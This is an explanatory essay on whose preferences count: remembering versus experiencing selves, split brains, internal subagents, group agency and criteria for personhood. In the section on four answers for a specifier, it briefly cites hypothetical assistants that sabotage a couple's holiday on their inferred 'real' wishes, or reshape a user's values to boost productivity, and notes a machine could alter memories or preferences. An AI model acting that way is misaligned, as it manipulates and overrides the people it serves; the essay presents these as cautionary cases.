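In a study by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to about 15°C, which most still found painful. The order of the trials varied. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

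The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, then fell by an average of 2.65 during the longer trial's extra half-minute. If discomfort was worst at the one-minute mark and then fell steadily, the longer trial added about 210 point-seconds of discomfort but lowered the average of the worst and final moments from 8.4 to 7.1. That average predicts people's memories of pain much better than the total does. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly.

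Kahneman later described such results as a conflict between an "experiencing self" and a "remembering self". But in the 1993 paper, he and his colleagues called the choice a mistake, and doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. Most students could tell which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this information. One muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense. This looks more like one person overlooking something than two selves with different wishes.

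*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined many studies and found that the worst or best moment of an experience and its ending have a large and robust effect on how people later judge it. But according to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), this effect weakens after several weeks, and people judge whole days mainly by how they felt on average. A remembering self with its own preferences would therefore have to use one rule to judge a day and another to judge a minute in cold water.

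Memories still affect what people do next. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, discusses a randomised trial in which doctors prolonged some colonoscopies by briefly leaving the instrument still at the end. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another, which could protect their health. Armitage nevertheless argues that doctors who prolong pain for this reason without telling patients fail to respect their autonomy. A machine that aimed only to give people pleasant memories would have a reason to do the same, or to alter the memories directly.

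### Two hemispheres in one body

Split-brain patients seem to offer better evidence of separate selves. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic result. A patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right reports only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the words into "hot dog".

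The two halves of a patient's brain may give different answers about what the patient wants. In 1977 Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga described a teenage boy who could respond to written questions with either half. He said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but when only the right half received the question, his left hand spelled out "automobile race". Many teenagers with intact brains also want two careers, so his different answers are only weak evidence that two people were answering.

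Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the usual view of split-brain patients. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review Pinto co-wrote, reports that these patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view, and can respond with either hand or in words. They often can't compare objects on opposite sides of their visual field. Perception therefore seems more divided than action. This could mean that two subjects coordinate their behaviour, or that one subject receives information in separate, unsynchronised streams. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet settle which is right.

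Later results are mixed. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), patient DDC was very poor at matching two items across the midline, though he felt confident about his answers. He could combine information from both sides when the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. Bekir and colleagues found the classic disconnection in three patients with completely severed corpora callosa, who could do tasks that one hemisphere could handle alone but performed at chance when the answer had to cross to the other. A fourth patient, who had kept only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, performed as if it were intact.

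Split-brain patients generally don't report a second personality, even when one hand seems to disobey them, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*. These reports are limited evidence against a second personality, because they come from the hemisphere that controls speech. But if a centimetre of connecting tissue is enough to unify a patient's behaviour, split brains give us little reason to divide a person with an intact corpus callosum into two.

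### Committees inside a person

People can also have conflicting wishes at the same moment. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either alone. This person won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, while someone who was indifferent would swap freely.

A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushroom, and each could veto any trade. Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. This doesn't show that such members exist within a person, since someone might refuse to swap toppings out of habit. Wentworth would bet that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one, but nobody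 has such a map.

Like traders in a market, committee members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In the main example in *Why Not Subagents?*, David and John must share a pizza, and they value three of the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They are then offered anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With vetoes they keep what they have, so David's average is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

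If they are three times as likely to start with anchovy, David would lose under this agreement. They can fix this if David gives up his veto with a probability of one in three. His average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that enough of these contracts would turn the committee into a single utility maximiser.

The argument assumes that the members expect the same offers, and it doesn't determine which utility function they will end up with. It also works better for wishes a person has at the same time than for those of earlier and later selves. Nora's earlier self can't negotiate with a later self who doesn't exist yet, though it can lock the money away.

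In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether the members should want to merge into a utility maximiser. Suppose two members each want as much cake as possible, there are ten cakes, and the merged agent gives their wishes weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Giving every cake to the favoured member scores 6, while an even split scores 5, so the merged agent gives the other member nothing. That member then has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo would prefer members to agree on procedures that remove the incentive to cheat, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose. He hopes for a "scale-free" theory that would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people and countries.

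Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, also wants a theory of agents made of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he says that some people have an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to find arrangements that all of his own motives can trust. He would like a mathematical way to express whether a whole is kind to its parts. Both proposals are still research programmes, so a specifier can't yet use them to decide how much say each part should have.

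### Four answers for a specifier

Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most plans for aligning AI choose between a person's conflicting wishes without saying so. A specifier could serve the person's reflective self, their current self, all their selves with some set of weights, or only the rankings on which the selves agree. These answers differ even in simple cases:

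| Whose ranking counts | £50 today or £100 in three days | Short or long cold-water trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective self | Probably £100 | Probably short |
| Current self | £50 | Long, for most students |
| All selves, with weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Only agreed rankings | No answer | No answer if the student would have taken the towel |

Serving the reflective self would protect Nora's savings, but someone has to specify how long she reflects and what she learns in that time. *The self-unalignment problem* describes an assistant that is asked to find a holiday for a couple. It simulates years of the user's inner debate, concludes that the user really wants to leave the relationship, and books a horrible place so that the couple will quarrel. The assistant may partly create the reflective self it serves, as some economists may partly create the hidden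 rational self they look for.

The current self is the easiest to consult, but following its preferences would let a trader charge Nora a small fee ten days ahead to replace the £50 with the £100, then another on the day to change it back. It might also be easier for the machine to change her preferences than to satisfy them. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of an assistant that makes someone more productive by weakening their interest in friends, family and art.

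Counting every self sounds fairer, but it requires us to choose how much weight each one gets. If Nora gets one vote a day from ten days ahead, eight votes go to the £100, two go to the £50, and one is a tie. If she hears about the offer only the day before, the £50 wins by two votes to none. For the cold water, the specifier would have to weigh 30 seconds of pain against a memory that could last for years.

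The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed the fourth answer in 2009. On their account, one option is clearly better than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This supports giving Nora £100 today rather than £50 today, but doesn't show whether she should wait. Bernheim and Rangel would let economists ignore choices that rest on a misunderstanding, which would settle more cases, but someone then has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

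A cautious specifier could follow the agreed rankings where they exist and otherwise let Nora decide in advance which commitments the machine should enforce. The advantage is that she makes the rules herself, but this still gives an earlier Nora authority over a later one.

### The person or the parts

The case for attributing preferences to the whole person is stronger than the case for any of these parts. Observers can identify Nora without first agreeing on a theory of her mind, but they need such a theory to identify her parts. Ainslie's model gives her a new self at each moment of choice, while Thaler and Shefrin's gives her a planner and many doers. Ngo defines a part as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, so a stricter standard of consistency divides her into more and smaller parts. Nobody has shown that the parts in one account match those in another.

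Nora's supposed selves also share a body and most of their memories. Whichever self takes the £50, tomorrow's Nora will remember taking it and live with the result. Because she has only one body, she can't act on two conflicting wishes at once, whereas two people who disagree can part and act separately.

Sharing a body doesn't settle whether there is one preference-holder or two. Conjoined twins may share a trunk and legs, yet each has their own memories and plans, and we count them as two people. If the hemispheres of a split-brain patient had separate, lasting plans that both could express, the case for counting two preference-holders would be much stronger. In daily life, however, these patients behave much like anyone else and say they feel unchanged by the operation.

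Attributing preferences to the whole person doesn't require giving that person a single ranking. We can say that Nora prefers £100 when both payments are far away and £50 when the £50 is immediate, just as someone may prefer coffee on calm days and tea before meetings.

Over decades, it is harder to defend counting the preferences of the whole person. On Parfit's account, the connections of memory and character between the stages of a life weaken gradually. Almost all of them survive three days, so their weakening can't justify Nora's steep discount, but many fade over forty years. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Revoking it requires his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for it. In middle age he asks. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made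 her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking can't release her from it.

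## Deciding whether groups have preferences of their own

We often attribute preferences to groups, as when people say that a company wants to expand or that a country wants peace. A machine that serves everyone's preferences would have to know whether the company has any apart from those of its staff and owners. The simplest answer, that a group prefers whatever most of its members prefer, can give the group contradictory views even when each member's views are consistent.

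### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal scholarship. A court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. Its three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
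| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A group can differ even more from its members. Suppose three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker thinks that two of these conditions hold, but each rejects a different one. Each condition therefore has majority support, although none of the workers thinks they should give up the pay rise.

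### The impossibility result

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered procedures for turning members' judgments into group judgments, and set three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
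- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets all three can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if they include each proposition or its negation, consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include whatever follows from them.

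The three judges show why. Anonymity and systematicity together require the court to decide whether to accept a proposition solely by how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these aren't both true. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach. It must then accept that the contract was valid, which contradicts accepting none of the three. A similar argument works for any larger odd number of judges. With an even number, a tie causes a contradiction.

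In practice, groups give up at least one of these conditions. A court that lets its chief judge decide gives up anonymity, and one that votes on the premises and derives the conclusion gives up systematicity. A group can also give up completeness by requiring a supermajority. With three propositions to settle, its judgments will be consistent if it accepts only those that more than two-thirds of members support. But two of three judges is exactly two-thirds, so this court would reach no judgment at all.

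Some groups never face the problem because their members, unlike these three judges, can line up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle.

### Judgments that no member shares

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group that repairs such inconsistencies can be an agent in its own right. An example from their earlier paper helps explain why groups need to do this. A political party promises by majority vote to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it decides this by majority vote too, it may end up with three inconsistent promises.

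After such repairs, we can't work out a group's attitude to a question from its members' attitudes to the same question. Suppose the three workers vote on the conditions and derive the decision from the results. They give up the pay rise, although all three oppose doing so. If all three had thought the danger trivial, they would still have opposed giving up the pay rise, but the group would have kept it. Since the members' views on the pay rise are the same in both cases, we need their views on the conditions, and the procedure that combines them, to predict the decision.

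*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and a capacity to act on both. List argues that some groups really are agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, for instance, and a firm may fit that model better than any human does. Workers on strike don't form a group agent merely by acting together, since we can explain what they do person by person. List accepts that the members' attitudes and the group's organisation together completely determine the group's attitudes.

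### Group talk as shorthand

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig denies that group agents exist. On his account, saying that we did something means that each of us, and nobody else, contributed to bringing it about. *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman's review of Ludwig's work, discusses the US Supreme Court's 1896 ruling that segregation was constitutional. For Ludwig, saying that the Court made this ruling means that only its members at the time were the agents who made it.

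Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, answers the discursive dilemma by distinguishing two meanings of "find". A judge can find, on the evidence, that a defendant is not guilty, but an official finding results from a joint procedure and no judge can make one alone. Before the vote, all the judges intend to convict if each condition for guilt gets a majority and to acquit otherwise. Each judge can therefore intend that they jointly convict without personally thinking the defendant guilty, so the verdict does not require a further agent with intentions of its own.

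Ludwig also argues that institutions have too few attitudes to be agents. A person's wish makes sense only in connection with many other wishes and beliefs, whereas a committee's mind may be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". Bratman reports that List and Pettit accept this standard but think groups can meet it when they respond to discursive dilemmas, since resolving one requires a group to connect its judgments. Bratman doubts that groups have to meet the same standard as individuals. He also suggests that an account like Ludwig's could explain what happens when a group acts, rather than show that groups never act.

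Ludwig is right that the dilemma doesn't reveal an extra mind. A single member can change the result by voting insincerely. If the court votes on the premises and Judge 1 wants the defendant to win, Judge 1 can vote that the contract is invalid, and the court will then find no liability. An explanation that mentioned only the court's beliefs would leave this out. But List and Pettit are right that we can't discover the court's judgment by polling the judges about liability. On either view, a machine needs to know a group's procedure to work out what the group has decided.

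### What a company wants

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an influential account of how companies form intentions. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for making decisions. This structure combines the acts and intentions of many people into a corporate decision.

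Suppose a company's board votes to build a factory, but most shareholders would rather receive the money as a dividend. On French's account, the company wants the factory if its rules let the board decide. If the rules require a shareholder vote on large investments, the company has not yet formed a preference. List and Pettit note that directors usually have the authority to keep a company's judgments coherent, but shareholders can revolt. If the shareholders replace the board and the new directors cancel the factory, the company's preference has changed, even though no shareholder's preference has changed.

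Ludwig proposes that a company's members are its shareholders, so that its actions are theirs. Bratman finds it odd that this leaves out managers who own no shares. The proposal is odder still in the factory case, where most shareholders oppose the decision that is supposedly theirs. Ludwig can reply that they authorised the board to act for them, but we can infer very little from that general authorisation about whether they want a factory.

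Manuel Velasquez argued, against French, that only people literally have intentions and that we merely speak as if companies did. If he is right, the board and the shareholders are two sets of people who want different things, and the company's rules determine which of them has authority. A machine told to "serve the company" would follow the board whether or not he is right. But if he is, the machine would have no reason to treat the company's preference as a separate one to weigh alongside those of the directors and shareholders.

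### Whether a household acts as one

Economists can test whether a family acts as one decision-maker without a theory of group minds. If a couple does, for example by pooling their money, what they buy should depend on their total income and not on which of them receives it. Ann and Ben, the two shoppers with different tastes for bread and books, would fail this test as a couple, because moving £50 from her income to his changed how much they spent on bread.

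Ordinary differences in income are a poor test of whether couples pool their income, because a woman who takes a job may also need different clothes for it. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, instead used a policy change in the late 1970s, when the UK government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Families then spent relatively more on goods for women and children, which is evidence against pooling.

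Tastes could have changed at the same time, so couples without children are a useful comparison. Economists later examined a wider range of goods and found the same shift among couples with children, but no similar shift among those without. Research on later changes in the size of the benefit found that parents spent it differently from other income, but largely on goods for adults. The reform is good evidence that who receives the money matters, though it doesn't establish that extra money for mothers always goes to children.

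A couple who fail the test may still make joint decisions by bargaining, with more influence going to whoever brings in more money. We could then attribute a single ranking to the household, but that ranking would change whenever the government switched a payment from one partner to the other.

### Whether a country acts as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a more general test, under which a group is a collective agent to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by giving it one simple utility function. They then compared their errors with those of a baseline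 that always predicted the original pollution level.

| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The countries behaved much like single agents under the first two rules but not under the third, in which a random citizen decides. A country run that way has no steady national goal, although the randomness would make the outcome hard to predict by any method.

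Passing this test doesn't mean that a country has preferences distinct from its citizens'. Under the median rule, it presumably does what the citizen in the middle wants. Jørgensen and colleagues also analyse a group that does have a goal of its own, a learning program with two parts: a "critic" that tries to predict rewards accurately, and an "actor" that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither part pursues the actual reward, but the researchers proved that we can correctly model the two together as one agent that pursues it.

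### Whether the United States is conscious

A group could have preferences without counting for its own sake. List thinks that companies are in this position, because he takes consciousness, or at least the potential for it, to be necessary for that kind of standing. He assumes that no existing group is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who hold that minds are entirely physical, can't easily make that assumption:

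1. Materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behaved like us could be conscious, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
3. Some of these aliens could have minds whose parts were spread out in space, so being spread out doesn't prevent consciousness.
4. The United States, with people among its parts, processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, monitors itself and reports on its own condition.

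The United States therefore seems to meet the standards that materialists apply to animals and aliens. When Schwitzgebel announced a draft of the paper in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left readers free to accept this conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference between the United States and the other cases, or become more sceptical of this style of metaphysics.

Kammerer (2015) proposes in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* that a group can't be conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this condition may not exclude every real group, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and that it seems designed only to avoid the unwelcome conclusion.

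List's objection has more independent support. He argues from neuroscience that consciousness occurs only where information is highly integrated, with massive, rapid feedback like that in the mammalian cortex. No existing organisation has anything like it. He allows that a huge population might produce it if each person simulated one neuron, as in Ned Block's thought experiment. The objection's weakness is that it generalises from mammals to every possible mind, a step that Schwitzgebel questions with his example of aliens.

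Even if the United States were conscious, we couldn't assume that it wanted what its government says it wants. Its experiences might have little to do with its official policies, much as a person's feelings may have little to do with which of their cells are dividing.

### Counting members twice

Many philosophers hold that only the interests of individuals count for their own sake. Groups can still have rights on this view. A university, for example, needs the right to own buildings and hire staff. List calls such rights derivative, because they are justified by helping beings who matter for their own sake.

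One argument for this position is that giving weight to a group's preferences would count some people twice. A member of a fishing club who wants a cleaner river would count once as a person and again through the club, while an angler who wants this just as much but belongs to no club would count only once. People could also gain influence by founding more clubs.

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended collective rights in 1986. He argued that a group can have a right to something its members share, such as the survival of their language, when no single member's interest would be enough to impose a duty on others. The right is based on the members' combined interests, so each interest counts once. Others think that some groups have rights as single entities, based on interests that are not just the sum of their members' interests.

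Raz's answer avoids double counting because it doesn't give the group any interests of its own. The stronger view, on which the group's own preferences count, is harder to defend. If the group wants what its members want, counting its preference does give the members extra weight. If it wants something they all oppose, as the worker-owned company does when it gives up the pay rise, counting its preference gives weight to a wish that no person has. Defenders of the view then need to explain why anyone should care about satisfying that wish, and if the group isn't conscious, it is hard to see how they could.

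### Group agents and AI systems

List suggests that a company is a special case of an AI system, with social rather than electronic hardware. The main difference he identifies is that members' attitudes make up a company's attitudes, while designers only help to cause an AI system's attitudes. He thinks AI systems, like companies, could have derivative rights. They might also matter for their own sake if their hardware supported the kind of integration he associates with consciousness.

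He also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or somebody else has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first requirement is too demanding. It adds that transferring liability works only by applying norms about group responsibility that we already have reason to accept, so AI doesn't need special ones. Fourie criticizes List for focusing mainly on moral agency. A company can create legal rights and duties by its actions whether or not it is a moral agent, and Fourie argues that we can consider the same possibility for AI.

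According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of the systems inside them. If only individuals' interests count, one can serve a human company by serving the people in it, but a fully automated company might have only owners and customers outside it. By List's criterion, the company's own preferences could count for their own sake only if the company itself were conscious, and the same condition applies to each AI system inside it.

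## Comparing criteria for being a person

The criteria that philosophers have proposed for being a person include consciousness, self-awareness, language, membership of the human species, and a place in a family or community. Healthy human adults meet nearly all of these criteria, but the criteria differ on babies, animals and machines, partly because their proponents had different purposes.

### What each criterion is for

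In the seventeenth century, John Locke wanted to explain who is answerable for a past action. He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. On this view, a man who is conscious of having robbed a shop last year is the same person as the robber and deserves the punishment. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett quotes Locke's remark that "person" is "a forensic term", meaning one that concerns responsibility.

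The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that persons, unlike other creatures, care which of their desires they act on. A smoker who wants to act on the desire to quit, rather than on the craving, has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, even if they smoke anyway. Someone who wants to crave heroin just to find out what it feels like doesn't have one, because they don't want to act on the craving. Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", and put small children and all non-human animals in this group.

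Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, wanted to know who has full moral rights. She imagines a space traveller who meets unfamiliar beings and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. She suggests looking for five traits:

1. consciousness, especially the capacity to feel pain;
2. the ability to solve new and fairly complex problems;
3. activity that neither genes nor outside forces fully control;
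4. communication about indefinitely many topics;
5. self-awareness.

Warren doesn't require all five. She thinks the first two may be enough, and that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person.

Dennett collects six conditions for being a person from other philosophers. A person is rational, has mental states that we can attribute to it, and is something towards which others take a certain attitude. It can also return that attitude, communicate in language, and be conscious of itself in a special way. Dennett argues that the first three go together and that each of the others depends on those before it. To return the attitude, a being needs beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. To communicate, it must also intend the listener to recognise what it is trying to do. A man who leaves china that his daughter has broken where his wife will see it wants his wife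 to learn about the accident, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he left it there for her. Self-consciousness, in Dennett's sense, involves questioning and persuading oneself as one would another person.

Dennett thinks that moral responsibility requires all six, but that they describe an ideal nobody fully meets. Any "passing grade" would therefore be arbitrary.

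The remaining criteria are mainly about whom we should protect. If the criterion is sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain, then anything that can suffer has interests that count. The legal scholar John Noonan held instead that anyone conceived by human parents is human, and used this to argue against abortion. Peter Singer, a philosopher who defends animals, replies that species is as irrelevant to morality as race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* compares being human to the luck of being born in Malaysia or Canada. On relational views, a being's moral standing comes from its place in other people's lives. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that relationships give special reasons only to the people in them. A father has special reasons to help his daughter, but strangers also have a duty not to harm her.

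### Six difficult cases

Many of the verdicts below come from applying the criteria to cases their proponents did not discuss.

| Criterion | Newborn | Adult with advanced dementia | Embryo | Chimpanzee | Company | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-conscious continuity (Locke) | No | Mostly lost | No | In part | No | Unclear |
| Wants about wants (Frankfurt) | No | Probably not | No | No | Arguably | Unclear |
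| Five traits (Warren) | Close | In part | No | Close | Probably not | Unclear |
| Six conditions (Dennett) | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| Species membership | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relationships | Usually | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The newborn and the adult with dementia fail most of the tests for responsible agents but pass those for beings that need protection. A company, even if it feels nothing, does better on the tests for responsibility because it can adopt rules about which of its aims should prevail, much as a person can have wants about their own wants.

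Most people think that babies and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* suggests that no existing account fully justifies this combination of views. A criterion of species membership fits these views, but it doesn't explain why biology should matter, and it would exclude Warren's aliens however intelligent they were.

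Warren's criteria imply that killing a newborn is not murder. In a 1982 postscript, she argues that it is still almost always wrong in a society like hers, because newborns are very close to being persons, other people want to adopt them, and most people value their lives. Much of this protection depends on what adults want, and Warren accepts that letting a baby die might not be wrong in a society too poor to care for it without endangering others. She calls chimpanzees "highly personlike", although a chimpanzee that feels pain and solves new problems arguably has the two traits she thinks may be enough to make something a person.

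An embryo has none of the traits Warren associates with persons, but it may develop them, and some might think this potential gives it a right to life. Warren replies with another story about her space traveller, in which aliens plan to turn each of his cells into a new person within seconds. She thinks he has a right to escape, even though those people would then never exist and he would lose only a day of freedom by staying. Her opponents could answer that an embryo is already developing into a person, while his cells would need the aliens to transform them.

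It is unclear whether language models meet the criteria for being a person, mainly because researchers disagree about whether they have experiences or real beliefs. Dennett argued in 1976 that typing Fortran, an early programming language, into a computer was not communicating with it, because a program runs whether or not the machine recognises what its user intends. This objection is much weaker for language models, because they often have to work out what a user means in order to answer a vague question.

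### Whether the traits form one cluster

In healthy adults, sentience, reasoning, language and self-awareness occur together because a human genome and years of life among other people normally produce all of them. By Boyd's standard, a cluster of traits with a common cause like this is good evidence of a natural kind. A newborn and an adult with dementia would also belong to this kind because the same ancestry and development shaped them, just as a three-legged dog is still a dog.

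But the category would also include a human embryo and exclude a chimpanzee. It looks like the human species, which Singer and Warren consider the wrong basis for moral standing. If the traits cluster because of how one species develops, we can't assume that they cluster elsewhere. After one conversation with an adult human, we can be almost certain that the person can feel pain. If we think a language model that converses equally well is as likely as not to feel anything, the same evidence leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it does. Redundancy then fails, because we can no longer infer the other traits from one of them.

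Dennett's account gives a reason why some of the traits would occur together in any mind. If communication requires beliefs about other minds, then aliens and machines that communicate must have such beliefs too. This could make responsible agency a natural category across species. Dennett's argument doesn't extend to sentience, since nothing in it implies that a being that reasons and communicates must feel pain.

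Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, describe a wider dispute about clusters without sharp edges. Some philosophers think theorists must decide what belongs in such a cluster, while others think fuzzy kinds can be perfectly real. "Person" poses a greater difficulty because the proposed criteria differ even on which traits are central.

### How people rate minds

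Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people treat having a mind as one quality or several. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters in pairs, making 78 comparisons. The characters included a fetus, a baby, adults, a frog, a chimpanzee, a robot and God. In most surveys, the respondent compared them on one of 18 mental capacities, for example by judging which of two characters was more able to feel pain.

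Two dimensions explained almost all the variation in the average ratings. The first, which the researchers called "experience", included hunger, fear, pain and joy and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The second, "agency", included self-control, planning and memory and accounted for 8 per cent. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. According to Harvard's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), they rated a fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state low on agency and near the middle on experience, which suggests raters disagreed about whether either can feel anything.

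A single scale would capture most of these ratings, but the smaller dimension matters for moral judgments. A character's agency correlated strongly (0.82) with how much people thought the character would deserve punishment for causing a death, while experience correlated only weakly (0.22). For reluctance to harm a character, the correlations were 0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 13 characters, and the respondents were far from representative of humanity. But the pattern matches the division between philosophers' criteria for responsibility and their criteria for protection.

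Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, thought this method revealed how people compare characters but not how they think mental capacities fit together. They asked US adults to rate characters on 40 capacities. In the first two studies, with 405 and 406 people, each person rated either a beetle or a robot. In the third, 200 people rated both, and in the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, from an adult human to a stapler.

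In all four studies, capacities fell into three groups. "Body" included hunger and pain, "heart" included guilt, pride and telling right from wrong, and "mind" included memory, sight and making choices. When the team repeated the earlier study using its original method, they again found two dimensions, experience and agency. Both results therefore seem sound, and the number of dimensions depends on whether people are comparing beings or capacities. Neither the earlier study nor the four newer ones found a separate quality of personhood, but none of them asked about it directly.

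### Whether the brain creates the category

In *Personhood and Neuroscience* (2007), Farah and Heberlein argue that "person" corresponds to no real category in the world. They discuss failed definitions such as Joseph Fletcher's proposal that humans with an IQ below 20 are definitely not persons and those below 40 might not be. These cutoffs are precise but arbitrary. Neuroscience doesn't provide a better line, because the fetal brain develops gradually, and an adult who lost the relevant neurons one at a time would probably lose their abilities gradually too.

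Farah and Heberlein then suggest why we feel so sure that persons exist. A network of brain regions responds to faces, bodies, purposeful movement and thoughts about other minds. Part of it seems to be innate, because a boy with brain damage from his first day of life never learned to recognise faces, although he could recognise other objects fairly well. The network also responds when we know nobody is there. In one experiment, people playing a computer game were more generous when the screen displayed cartoon eyes.

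Because this network is separate from the systems that represent other things, it may make a gradual difference feel absolute. Farah and Heberlein imagine a brain with an extra system that responds only to red. Its owner would see that red shades into orange, yet would still feel that things either had redness or lacked it. They also compare persons with phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought materials gave off when they burned. The chemists applied the word consistently, but it didn't refer to anything real. Farah and Heberlein think our concept of a person is less mistaken than that, since some things clearly do have minds like ours. They recommend asking how aware a being is and what interests it has, instead of whether it is a person.

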